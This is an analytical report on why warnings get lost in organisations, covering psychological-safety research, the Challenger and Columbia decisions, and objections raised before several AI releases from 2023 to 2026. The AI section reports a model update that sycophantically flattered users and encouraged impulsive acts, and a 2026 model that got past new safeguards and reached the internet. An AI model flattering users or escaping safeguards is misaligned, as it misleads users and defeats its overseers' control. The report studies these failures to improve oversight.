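A team has psychological safety when its members share the belief that they can raise a problem or admit a mistake without suffering for it. Amy Edmondson came to the idea through an unexpected result. In the early 1990s she joined a study of medication errors in hospitals and measured how well the nursing teams worked together. She predicted that better teams would make fewer errors, but across eight units, the teams with better leadership and relationships had higher recorded error rates.

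In *Learning from failure in health care*, Edmondson considers why good teams had more reported errors. They might have been getting sicker patients, but the relationship became slightly stronger when she allowed for severity of illness. Or they might have made no more errors than other teams and simply reported more of them. A researcher who had seen neither the error data nor the team surveys spent a couple of days in each unit, interviewing nurses and watching them work. He found large differences in how willing people were to discuss mistakes, which fitted the second explanation. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse in one of the punitive units who, after a mistake, was made to feel like "a two-year-old who had been bad".

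A recorded error rate depends on both how many errors people make and how many they report. A unit that makes 10 errors and reports 8 looks worse than one that makes 20 and reports 5. A study of eight units is too small to separate the two influences precisely, but the result agrees with evidence from company hotlines that more reports can be a good sign. An executive who praises the team that reports the fewest concerns may be rewarding it for withholding them.

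The units differed even within the same hospital organisations, and Edmondson concluded that psychological safety varies between work groups and depends mainly on the local leader. A good company-wide average can therefore hide a silent team, which matters a great deal if that team tests the most dangerous capability.

Edmondson's later work with Anita Tucker points to a cause of silence that has little to do with fear. Tucker studied nurses in nine hospitals known for excellent nursing. About once an hour, the nurses ran into an obstacle such as missing supplies or information. In 93% of cases they applied a quick fix, for instance by taking supplies from the next unit. In only 7% did they address the cause, which could mean simply mentioning the problem to someone who might be able to help. The nurses were short of time, took pride in coping alone and thought it rude to bother busy colleagues.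 Similarly, an engineer who reruns a crashing safety test until it finishes may not report the crash because it hasn't occurred to her that it is a warning.

### What a single ally changes

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch studied social pressure in experiments that involved no boss and put no one's career at risk. A participant had to say which of several lines matched another in length, after a group of people secretly working for Asch had all given the same wrong answer. Many participants went along with the group at least some of the time, though the right answer was obvious. They conformed far less when just one other person gave the right answer.

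Someone who doubts that a model is safe can't check the answer by looking, as Asch's participants could, so she has more reason to suspect that the majority knows something she doesn't. This probably makes a lone doubter at a company even less likely to speak up than Asch's participants were. But she may find an ally more easily, because most of the silent people in Milliken's study believed that colleagues shared their worry. Several people in one meeting may each be waiting for someone else to speak first.

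### Fear and futility

People who see a problem may stay silent out of fear, because they expect to suffer for speaking, or out of futility, because they expect to achieve nothing by it. Milliken and colleagues compare the decision to a weighing of likely gains and losses, which shows why fear and futility need different remedies. Suppose a tester thinks that an objection has a chance *q* of stopping a bad release. If she values stopping it at *B* and expects to suffer harm *C* for objecting, she speaks when *q* × *B* is greater than *C*.

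Suppose an employee sees a problem and values getting it fixed at 100. She thinks an objection has a 5% chance of success, and she expects to lose 8 by making it. Her expected gain is 5, which is less than the loss, so she says nothing. The company can change her mind by halving the loss to 4 or by doubling the chance of success to 10%. But if she thinks the chance is zero, no amount of protection will persuade her, since even a perfectly safe objection takes an evening to write. If she thinks objecting will end her career, a loss of 150, even a guarantee of success will not be enough.

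People don't decide whether to speak up by calculation alone. Milliken and her colleagues note that frightened people recall bad outcomes more easily and so may exaggerate the danger. Raising a problem is also unpleasant in itself, because it makes the speaker more anxious, while suggesting an improvement makes her proud, according to Psych Safety's summary of Morrison's 2023 review of the field.

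*Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) combined the results of many earlier studies in a meta-analysis and found a correlation of only −0.15 between how much people speak up and how much they hold back. One therefore accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. On any single issue a person either speaks or doesn't, but over a year the same engineer may raise ten small doubts and withhold the one about her director's favourite project, so an executive who hears many objections may still not be hearing the important ones.

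Speaking up depended more on whether people thought they could have an impact, while silence depended more on psychological safety. According to Psych Safety's summary of the paper, perceived impact accounted for 67% of the explained variation in speaking up, and psychological safety for 28%. For silence, the shares were 11% and 85%. The variation that the statistical model explained may be a modest part of the total. Over six months, employees' earlier beliefs about impact and safety predicted their later behaviour, but their earlier behaviour did not predict their later beliefs.

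*When Is Silence Golden* (Hao, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) pooled 168 samples with 63,134 employees and found a similar split. Psychological safety again mattered most for silence, while autonomy was among the factors that mattered most for speaking up. The two teams probably drew on many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two new surveys would be.

Protection and anonymous channels can reduce people's fear of objecting. But a company that offers them can still teach people that objecting is useless if it doesn't visibly act on earlier concerns.

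### Intending to report and reporting

Researchers who use Near and Miceli's model of whistleblowing sort the influences on an observer's decision to report into personal factors (such as rank and age), situational factors (such as the threat of retaliation) and organisational factors (such as training and reporting channels). Most of these researchers have asked people what they would do in an imagined case, because real whistleblowers are hard to find.

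*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the setting and the wrongdoing were more strongly correlated with the intention to report than with actual reporting. Studies of intention therefore make whistleblowing look more predictable than it is, but differences in the designs of the pooled studies could account for some of the gap.

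In *Intention without action*, Oelrich (2021) surveyed 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia. Almost one in five had suspected a serious economic crime at their current company, and he asked them whether they had reported it. He asked the rest whether they would report one. Those imagining a case averaged 3.35 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant undecided. Those who had faced a real case averaged 2.70, with reporting scored as 5 and not reporting as 1, which means that about 42% had reported it.

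Fear of retaliation seemed to matter more in real cases. Each extra point of fear went with a drop of 0.32 points in reporting, against 0.08 in imagined cases. Some of this difference may come from the scoring, because real decisions were scored either 1 or 5, while imagined ones could fall in between. When Oelrich compared real decisions with only the firmest intentions, using a method designed for yes-or-no answers, the effect of fear was nearly equal in both. His measure of fear also included the worry that nobody would investigate the case thoroughly, which is closer to a belief that reporting is futile.

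Codes of conduct, training and similar measures were associated with more reporting but not with less fear. Rank and length of service made no detectable difference to reporting, although Near and Miceli expected powerful people to report more. This fits poorly with the evidence on powerlessness, though rank is only a rough guide to how powerful a person feels.

### How far the findings carry over

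In many of these surveys, the same person rates her boss and her own silence, so someone who is unhappy at work may give bad marks to both. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice*, a review of 84 studies, found a correlation of 0.36 between burnout and staying silent or speaking up less, but this doesn't show which causes the other. Exhausted people may lack the energy to object, or keeping their worries to themselves may exhaust them. Sherf's six-month study, the experiment on powerlessness and Edmondson's independent observer are better evidence because each avoids at least one of these weaknesses.

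Most of the people in these studies also had ordinary worries, such as pay or a lazy colleague. Studies of physical safety at work are a closer match to release decisions. Tedone, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues pooled 49 studies with 50,856 participants in *See something, say something* and found that people speak up more about hazards when their leaders and co-workers support safety. But a worker who reports a faulty machine may be protecting herself and her friends, whereas the victims of a bad release may be strangers. On the other hand, people report serious wrongdoing more readily than minor wrongdoing, so a researcher who expects a catastrophe may speak up when an accountant with a small complaint would not.

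### Predictions for a release decision

If the findings do carry over, a developer should be able to confirm the following predictions from its own records and staff surveys.

1. **Replies bring more objections than promises of protection do.** After a company starts answering every objection in writing, staff should raise more of them before the next release. A new rule against retaliation should do less for that number, but should reduce the share of staff who tell an anonymous survey that they are holding something back.
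2. **Open teams look worse on paper.** Teams that rate their leader as approachable should record more concerns per release, even when outside testers find no more faults in their work. If the testers do find more faults, worse work may explain the concerns.
3. **The first objection releases others.** More people should object once one colleague has done so, and notes that they wrote beforehand should show that they already had doubts. If the notes show none, they were probably following the first speaker.
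4. **Doubts arrive earlier when nobody has to prove them.** If a company stops asking for firm data or a proposed fix, objections should come sooner, with more false alarms among them.
5. **A senior audience suppresses objections.** The same people should raise more doubts in private with their manager than in a review that their manager's superiors attend.
6. **Deadlines turn warnings into workarounds.** As a launch approaches, test logs should show a growing share of failures that someone fixed or reran without telling anyone.
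7. **Staff overestimate their own candour.** The share who say they would object to an unsafe release should be larger than the share who did object when they believed they were looking at one.

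## How spoken concerns were lost at NASA

NASA lost the Space Shuttle Challenger 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and the shuttle Columbia on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003. Each accident killed seven astronauts. In both cases, engineers had raised the fatal problem beforehand, but much of what they said never reached the officials who could have acted on it. Two disasters can't show how often warnings at NASA were right, but the investigations recorded in unusual detail how warnings changed as they moved up the hierarchy.

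### How a damaged seal became acceptable

The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were made of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings at each joint between segments had to keep hot gas from escaping, the second as a backup for the first. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised the work. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces the joint problem to a 1977 test, in which the joint opened slightly under pressure instead of closing as its designers had expected. Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, wrote two memos objecting to the design, and his branch chief signed them. The commission found no reply to either memo, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

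In 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring might not seal once the joint had opened. It reclassified the joint as one where a single failure could destroy the shuttle, and NASA waived the rule that required a backup. Managers still treated the second ring as a backup in all but the worst cases.

The designers had expected no hot gas to touch the rings. In November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one of them. Thiokol later calculated that the gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches, and showed in the laboratory that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. NASA accepted this margin of about 5% as a reason to keep flying. On a flight in April 1985, the first ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, and the gas also damaged the second ring. Marshall blamed a leak test that had been too weak to reveal a bad seal. The astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the commission,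 later pointed out that if the calculation was wrong for this joint, managers should have doubted it for the others.

Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, responded in July 1985 with a launch constraint. A launch constraint formally bars flying until someone resolves a problem or justifies flying with it. Mulloy then waived it for six flights in a row. He told the commission that the constraint obliged his project to review the latest evidence before each flight. NASA's rules required Marshall to report the constraint to the shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich. Neither Aldrich nor Jesse Moore, the headquarters official above him, knew about the constraint or the waivers.

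Thiokol's engineers were growing more worried. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly warned his vice-president that a failed joint could kill the crew. In October Robert Ebeling began a report on the repair team's slow progress with the word "HELP!" He thought Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seal, but when the commission asked whether he had said so, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

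### The night before Challenger's launch

The forecast for the morning of 28 January was well below freezing. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and on that flight hot gas had blown past the first ring and left black soot behind it. Cold rubber springs back slowly, and in flight the ring had to seal within a fraction of a second. In Thiokol's bench tests, a ring at 75°F lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds, and a ring at 50°F had not regained contact after ten minutes.

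The Rogers Commission reconstructed the evening of 27 January from testimony (all times are Eastern):

- **5:45 pm.** Thiokol's engineers describe their worry by telephone and suggest waiting until noon or the afternoon. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, hears a recommendation to delay and suggests alerting Aldrich. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, hears only questions that need study, and does not tell Aldrich.
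- **8:45 pm.** A second call begins. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, advises against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who runs Thiokol's booster programmes, supports him. George Hardy of Marshall says he is appalled by the advice but would not launch against it. Mulloy disputes the evidence.
- **10:30 pm.** Thiokol leaves the line for what should be five minutes and takes about 30. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argue against launching until they see that nobody is listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice-president, tells Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decide without polling the engineers.
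- **11:00 pm.** Kilminster recommends launching. Reinartz asks whether anyone disagrees, and nobody speaks.
- **11:30 pm.** Mulloy and Reinartz telephone Aldrich about rough seas where ships are to recover the boosters. They do not mention the O-rings.
- **5:00 am.** Marshall's director, William Lucas, hears that some people at Thiokol had been concerned and that the matter is settled.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay after the call. He was told that the decision was not his concern.

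Challenger launched with the O-rings at about 31°F. Aldrich, Moore, the launch director and the director of the Kennedy Space Center testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Mulloy defended his decision not to tell Aldrich, saying that the issue had been resolved at his level and that the launch broke no formal temperature limit. The commission thought it highly unlikely that fully informed officials would have launched. Some of them said the same after the disaster, but Hardy's remark is better evidence because he made it during the call, before the launch. Thiokol's objection would have stopped the launch if its managers hadn't withdrawn it.

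### From proving it safe to proving it unsafe

Before a flight, a contractor normally had to show that its equipment was ready. Lund testified that the roles reversed that evening: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He said he noticed the change only days later, though Boisjoly had felt it during the call.

Nobody could have proved that all the seals would fail. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of them had held on Challenger's last flight, so such a proof would have been wrong. Boisjoly agreed. He had argued that the cold took the joint outside the conditions in which anyone knew how it behaved.

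Suppose the engineers had put the chance of failure at 10%. A manager who launches only if the risk is shown to be below 1% would wait, while a manager who delays only if failure is shown to be more than 90% likely would launch. The two managers would make opposite decisions from the same evidence for any estimate between 1% and 90%.

The length of the expected delay also depended on how people framed the choice. Thiokol's first suggestion would have delayed the launch by only part of a day, but Mulloy was thinking about a general 53°F limit, which might have grounded the shuttle for months. He acknowledged that he might have used some of the words in the question attributed to him: "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" His worry justified debating the limit later but gave little reason to launch the next morning.

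The engineers also had better evidence than they presented. When someone asked Boisjoly for numbers, he said he had none. Another participant objected that a flight at 75°F had also produced soot. The managers compared only the flights with damage and saw no pattern, because those flights had taken place in both warm and cool weather. After the accident, the commission added the undamaged flights to the comparison and found damage on 3 of 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all 4 at 63°F or below.

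If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cool flights would be among the seven damaged ones was only about 0.3%. The commission chose its cutoff for cool flights after the accident, and those four flights also came after NASA had raised the pressure of its leak check, which seems to have increased the damage. But even among the 15 flights after that change, the chance is only about 1%. This comparison could not have shown how likely a failure was at 31°F, since no shuttle had flown in such cold, but it could have answered the objection about the warm flight. The managers left out the undamaged flights, which is the same kind of mistake as studying only disasters.

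### Columbia and the missing pictures

Columbia was also destroyed by an old problem. Insulating foam broke off the shuttle's external fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. NASA's design rules forbade such debris, yet the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that foam from the same part of the tank had come off on about 10% of the flights with usable pictures. NASA had formally classed each earlier case it noticed as an anomaly to resolve before the next flight. When foam came off again in October 2002, managers instead ordered a study of the cause. They then postponed the study's deadline until after two more flights, the second of which was Columbia's last.

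Photo analysts spotted the debris strike on 17 January 2003, the day after launch. No camera had a clear view of the damage, so the head of their group, Bob Page, asked a shuttle manager, Wayne Hale, to seek military images of the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight* counts this as the first of three separate requests, and identifies at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage. Rodney Rocha, the chief engineer for the shuttle's heat protection, emailed a manager on 19 January to ask whether the crew would inspect the wing, but never got an answer. On 20 January, the engineers assessing the debris agreed they needed pictures.

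Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, heard of a possible request six days into the flight. According to The Seattle Times' *NASA vows to change its culture of silence* (2003), she spent the day trying to find out who had made it, but couldn't. Programme managers cancelled a request that engineers at Kennedy had started, apologised to the Defense Department because the engineers had not used the proper channels, and promised to prevent it from happening again. CBS News reported that a NASA official also rejected an offer of help from an Air Force surveillance agency. Tim Furniss also reported testimony that an offer had been declined, but identified the agency as the National Imagery and Mapping Agency.

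Cancelling the request settled who was allowed to ask for pictures, but nobody had judged whether the pictures were necessary. Managers then told the engineers to show a "mandatory need" for them, without explaining how. The engineers needed the pictures to find out whether the wing was badly damaged, but they couldn't get them without showing that it might be.

The engineers did not take the dispute to Ham's team. *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish* (Spaceflight Now, 2003) reported her defence that she had never received a formal request for pictures, and the transcripts it cites confirm that nobody discussed the requests at her team's meetings. The team met five times during the 16-day flight, although the rules required a meeting every day. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the discouraged engineers had left a slide about better pictures out of their presentation.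 When Ham asked whether anyone had anything to add, they said nothing. They had no numbers to support their concern, and she had already made her view clear.

The engineers had given their managers an analysis that sounded more certain than it was. It came from Crater, a computer model for estimating damage from small debris, and the foam was about 400 times larger than anything used to validate the model. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the heat-resistant tiles, but the engineers discounted the result because the model had exaggerated damage in tests with small objects. Their doubts about the analysis never fully reached Ham's team.

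Ham also believed that the crew could do little about any damage. If she was right, pictures would have been of little use, however badly the foam had damaged the wing. But NASA did not test that assumption during the flight, and the board later described a repair and a rescue mission that might have brought the crew home. Furniss reports that the board's chairman, Hal Gehman, said it was unknown whether the images would have changed the outcome.

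### Vaughan's explanation

In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains both accidents by how NASA as a whole handled risk. Her explanation has three connected parts.

She calls the first the normalisation of deviance. When people accept a departure from the design and nothing terrible happens, the decision becomes a precedent for accepting the next one. After a few repetitions, people treat the departure as normal. The warnings were hard to read at the time. Some were mixed, because a flight without damage would follow one with damage. Others seemed weak because they arose in unusual conditions that engineers did not expect to recur, such as the record cold before the January 1985 flight. Foam strikes became so routine that people took them as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. Each decision made sense to the people who made it, and they usually followed the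 rules.

The second part is the culture of production. NASA had promised Congress and the White House frequent flights on a limited budget, and its engineers had to meet deadlines and cost targets as well as technical standards. They stopped launches for an obvious danger, such as a cracked fuel duct, but they did not take months to thoroughly study a vague problem that the shuttle had survived many times. Following every procedure also convinced people that they had done everything possible for safety.

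Vaughan's third part, structural secrecy, means that the way an organisation divides its work hides the seriousness of a problem from the people who oversee it, even if nobody intends this. NASA's senior reviewers depended on the project's engineers for their analysis. After the January 1985 flight, Thiokol named low temperature as a concern in an 18-page briefing. By the time the review reached headquarters, Marshall had reduced this to a single chart, in which it called the risk acceptable and did not mention temperature. NASA's safety staff could not correct this because they relied on the shuttle programme for money and information. Nobody invited them to the Challenger teleconference, and at the Columbia meetings they listened and agreed.

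Barry Turner had described a similar pattern in *Man-made Disasters* (1978). He studied 85 accidents and disasters and found that each had a long incubation period in which people ignored or misread signs of danger, which he called "failures of foresight". Vaughan's account adds that people don't intervene during this period partly because every uneventful month seems to confirm that the problem is harmless. However, Turner's cases were all disasters, and many organisations operate for years with faults that never hurt anyone, so his pattern is more useful for deciding what to inspect than for judging whether a particular fault will be fatal.

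### Did the managers know?

A simpler, rival reading is that managers knew the risk was serious and gave way to the schedule. The Rogers Commission came close to this reading when it found that Thiokol's management had reversed itself at Marshall's urging, "to accommodate a major customer". *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, summarises the commission's view as that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. The dispute is over whether they knew or only should have known.

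If managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives, we would expect private fear or deliberate concealment. If they had come to see the damage as normal, we would expect them to have been as calm in private as in public.

The Columbia record fits Vaughan better. The board found no series of increasingly worried memos about foam like the one the booster engineers had written. Even after the accident, the programme manager, Ron Dittemore, publicly doubted that foam could have caused it. But a message Ham sent him on 21 January complicates this account. She wrote that the argument for flying after the October strike had been "lousy then and still is", so she knew the official reasoning was weak. She was also due to help manage the next launch, and the board concluded that her priority was to avoid delaying it.

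The years of O-ring damage before the Challenger accident also mostly fit Vaughan's explanation. In January 1985 Mulloy demanded a full account of the damage for the next flight review, and in July he imposed the launch constraint. He probably would not have done either if he had been trying to hide the danger. On the night before the launch, he cited tests in which an O-ring had worked at 30°F, and Hardy in effect offered Thiokol a veto.

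The rival reading fits Thiokol's managers better, because they knew they were overruling their engineers while an important customer waited. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favour of the launch. Mason said that the managers had given more weight to a test in which a badly cut O-ring still sealed, and that Marshall's comments had made little difference to him, though he had an obvious motive for saying so. This evidence does not show that the managers expected the seal to fail.

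Structural secrecy also explains only part of what happened. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters on the damage, in enough detail that the Rogers Commission thought it should have led to action before the next flight. But they also advised headquarters that it was safe to keep flying. This supports Vaughan's point that how people defined the risk mattered more than whether they had heard of it. She goes too far, though, in writing that everyone at the agency knew the history of the problems, since Aldrich and Moore didn't know about the launch constraint.

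Vaughan worked on the board's staff and its report uses her concepts, so its agreement with her is only weak independent support for her account.

The two readings also imply different remedies. If managers knowingly took the risk, the answer is to replace them and punish anyone who does the same. If people had stopped seeing the damage as a risk, their replacements will probably stop seeing it too. After Challenger, NASA transferred the responsible managers or let them retire early, and 17 years later new managers made a similar mistake. This favours Vaughan's reading, but it isn't a clean test, because NASA had also changed its structure and procedures, and budget cuts later undid some of the improvements.

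### Can better design prevent such losses?

Researchers disagree about whether any organisation can reliably avoid this kind of failure. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous technology with very few accidents. Their best-known cases were aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and others often add the US Navy's nuclear-reactor programme. The Berkeley group credited the good records to overlapping checks, constant training, leaders who put safety first, and a habit of letting the person who knows most take charge in an emergency; on a carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor can stop a landing.

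Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have accidents however well people run them, because their parts affect one another in ways that nobody foresees and trouble spreads too quickly for anyone to stop it. Unforeseen problems require people on the spot to use their own judgement, while fast-moving ones require strict central control, and Perrow doubted that an organisation could have both. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan compared Perrow's theory with high reliability theory, using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a series of alarming near misses behind a safety record that looked excellent. He argued that people have political reasons to hide mistakes, and that backups can make a system more complicated and its operators less careful.

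Each side can find support in the shuttle's history. Both accidents began with a single component that had shown signs of trouble for years, rather than with the unforeseeable interactions that Perrow described. An organisation that deferred to its experts might well have prevented both. But the second O-ring illustrates Sagan's point about backups, because managers kept citing it after NASA had officially stopped relying on it.

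The deeper disagreement is about whether an organisation can keep good safeguards in place. After Challenger, the Rogers Commission told NASA to create a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over all safety work. NASA created the office without that authority, and local safety teams still got their money from the activities they were supposed to check. Defenders of the high-reliability view can therefore say that NASA never tried their design, though Sagan's supporters can reply that organisations with tight budgets weaken safeguards in this way.

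The 87 shuttle flights without a loss between the Challenger and Columbia accidents don't establish whether NASA's reforms worked. NASA lost 2 shuttles in 113 flights through the Columbia accident. At that average rate, it would have had about a one-in-five chance of 87 safe flights in a row even if the reforms had achieved nothing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board judged that by 2003, managers and engineers were "clearly overconfident". Safeguards are still worth building, but someone has to keep checking whether they work.

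### Where to look for a weakened message

An auditor can use the two cases to check whether concerns reach decision-makers intact.

1. **Downgraded problems.** Ask what anyone fixed before a problem moved to a less serious category. NASA downgraded foam loss in 2002 without knowing its cause.
2. **Closed problems.** Ask for proof of the repair. Days before Challenger's launch, staff at Marshall wrongly marked the O-ring problem as closed, following a request from Thiokol. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who had proposed closing it, explained, "Because I was asked to do it."
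3. **Repeated exceptions.** Count consecutive waivers of the same rule, and check whether anyone above the person granting them knows.
4. **Broken predictions.** Compare each "maximum expected" figure with what happened next. If reality exceeded it, find out who reconsidered the other decisions that relied on the same method.
5. **Summaries.** Read the analysts' original beside the version that executives saw. Look for missing conditions and uncertainties. Ham's team heard the Crater results in an informal spoken summary.
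6. **Differences in hearing.** Ask the speaker and the listener separately what the recommendation was. Lovingood and Reinartz heard different advice in the same call.
7. **The burden of proof.** Establish who had to prove what at earlier reviews, and whether this changed when someone objected.
8. **Refused tests.** Look for objections that managers dismissed for lack of evidence after refusing to collect that evidence.
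9. **Requests through the wrong channel.** Check that someone judged the request on its merits and told the person who made it.
10. **Private reversals.** When a recommendation changes during a break, find out who took part, what new evidence they had and whether the objectors agreed.
11. **Silence at the end of a meeting.** Check whether the chair asked each person by name. Reinartz and Ham both put an open question to the whole group. NASA later adopted a formal procedure for dissent.
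12. **"Resolved" concerns.** Ask the people who raised a concern whether they changed their minds. Lucas heard that everyone had agreed, but Boisjoly had left the meeting "feeling badly defeated".

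## Objections raised before AI releases, 2023 to 2026

Investigators of the two shuttle accidents could question witnesses and read internal files. For AI releases, the public record consists mainly of what employees have told journalists and what companies have chosen to publish. In some of the cases below, it is unclear from that record whether an objection reached anyone who could act on it.

### Bard's risk evaluation

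Google released its chatbot Bard in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's success. Two employees who reviewed AI products under Jen Gennai, the director of Google's Responsible Innovation group, had recommended in Bard's risk evaluation that Google block the release. They worried that Bard produced dangerous or false statements, and thought it was not ready despite its safeguards. The New York Times reported this from two unnamed people, according to an Insider article that Inferse republished.

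Accounts differ on what happened to the document next. People who spoke to the Times said that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai told Insider that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent the resulting analysis to a committee of senior product, research and business leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch. She told the Times that the reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to proceed.

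The two accounts conflict over the risks, but not necessarily over the recommendation. If the reviewers had no right to advise on the launch, removing their advice would have been a matter of procedure, but the committee would still have lost information. Executives can learn from a list of risks what might go wrong, but not that the people whose job was to study those risks thought the product should wait. The first three of the five steps from noticing a problem to acting on it therefore worked. It is disputed whether the fourth did, which was to carry the concern intact to the decision-maker.

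Google later said it had released Bard conservatively, with significant limits. Those limits may have been a reasonable response to the objection, but only if the committee knew about it.

### GPT-4o's launch date

In July 2024, three anonymous OpenAI employees told The Washington Post that the company had rushed safety tests of its GPT-4o model to meet a May launch date. One said that OpenAI planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, and that it "basically failed at the process," according to Ayag's summary of the Post's report for the news site Rappler. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the company had not cut corners, though she acknowledged the strain on employees. The company had arranged for human evaluators in different cities to be ready to run tests, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

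Ayag's summary does not mention anyone who objected before the launch. The three employees may have objected in May and been overruled, or they may have said nothing until they spoke to a reporter two months later. The case is therefore better evidence about the tests than about dissent. Rushed testing mainly harms the first step, noticing problems, because people have less time to examine the model.

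The party is weak evidence of recklessness, since a company can book a venue and still cancel. Whether any test result could have changed the release date would matter much more. If everyone understood that none could, testers had little reason to report a doubtful result, even if they felt safe doing so.

### The update that felt "slightly off"

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an objection that the company overruled when it released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Before each launch, experienced model designers spend a long time talking to the new model to catch faults that the formal tests might miss. Some of them said that this update's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The formal tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the designers' concerns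 alone, but decided to launch it.

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was sycophantic: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. That night, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

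The trial with users before launch was unlikely to catch sycophancy because it measured what users liked, and OpenAI had trained the update partly on the same thing. In reinforcement learning, a company scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

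Suppose 5% of updates are sycophantic, and users like 95% of those and 80% of sound ones. A favourable trial then raises the chance that an update is sycophantic from 5% to about 6%. If the testers are four times as likely to be uneasy about a sycophantic update as about a sound one, whatever the trial result, their unease raises the chance further, to 20%. In this example, it would be a mistake to treat the trial as reassurance and the testers' unease as a minor worry.

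The testers' warning was vague, however. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. They noticed a symptom but didn't work out what it meant, so the first step succeeded and the second only partly succeeded. The message reached the decision-makers, and the process failed at the fifth step.

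OpenAI's rules made it easy to overrule testers who found the model's manner unpleasant, because that objection was not grounds for delaying a launch. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI measured faults such as hallucination and deception more to track overall progress than to block a release, and it had no pre-launch test for sycophancy.

With hindsight, OpenAI calls the launch "the wrong call". But it also looks like a misjudgement on the evidence available at the time, because the company already knew that it had trained the update partly on user ratings and had no test for sycophancy. In its defence, OpenAI could reverse the update quickly, which limited the harm. But giving the testers a few more days to find out what felt wrong would have had less downside than either launching or abandoning the update.

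The company promised to treat behavioural faults as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is a qualitative judgement and the user trials look good. It also promised to give testers' impressions more weight, to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, and in some cases to let volunteers try a model before launch.

### The emails about monitoring

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the security incident of July 2026 and received a reply, although the headline of the report by Frenkel and colleagues says the company ignored them. According to the longer version printed in DT Next, the executives told them that the tests needed to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The reply, as reported, did not address the question about monitoring, and the employees said that OpenAI added no security measures.

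Reporters saw the emails, so this case is better documented than the Bard and May 2024 cases. Two employees also described months of other concerns about testing, and questions about weaknesses in the software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. They said the company dismissed these or acted too slowly. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company took all such concerns seriously and had internal channels for them, but recognised "a need to move faster" on security.

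The employees were right that monitoring was a weakness, but the monitoring they wanted might have reduced the damage without preventing the attack. Afterwards, OpenAI installed tools that should alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity and automatically stop the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Such alerts could have shortened the attack, which nobody was watching. Yet in September OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had got through new safeguards and reached the internet, and a review of past activity found other cases that had gone undetected.

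*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026) cites five people who said that some staff had raised security concerns internally before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. No published record shows what executives thought of these complaints, but if they had heard them for more than three years without a catastrophe, they may have come to treat them as routine, much as NASA's managers did with falling foam.

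Outsiders had trouble with the official route too. In September 2026, researchers at the Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that exposed users' private chats on a compromised device. Patrick Wardle of the foundation said the report languished in OpenAI's official programme until he contacted friends at the company and its head of information security, who responded promptly.

### Adult mode and GPT-6.1 Astra

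OpenAI eventually dropped one plan that had drawn objections from several sources. In October 2025, chief executive Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults, starting in December. In January 2026, the company briefed its council of outside advisers on wellbeing, and all eight opposed the plan, but OpenAI continued working on it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, the advisers warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would almost certainly get access.

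The company could check the warning about minors. At one point, its age-estimation system mistook about 12% of minors for adults and would have let them in. The claim about emotional dependence was much harder to measure before launch.

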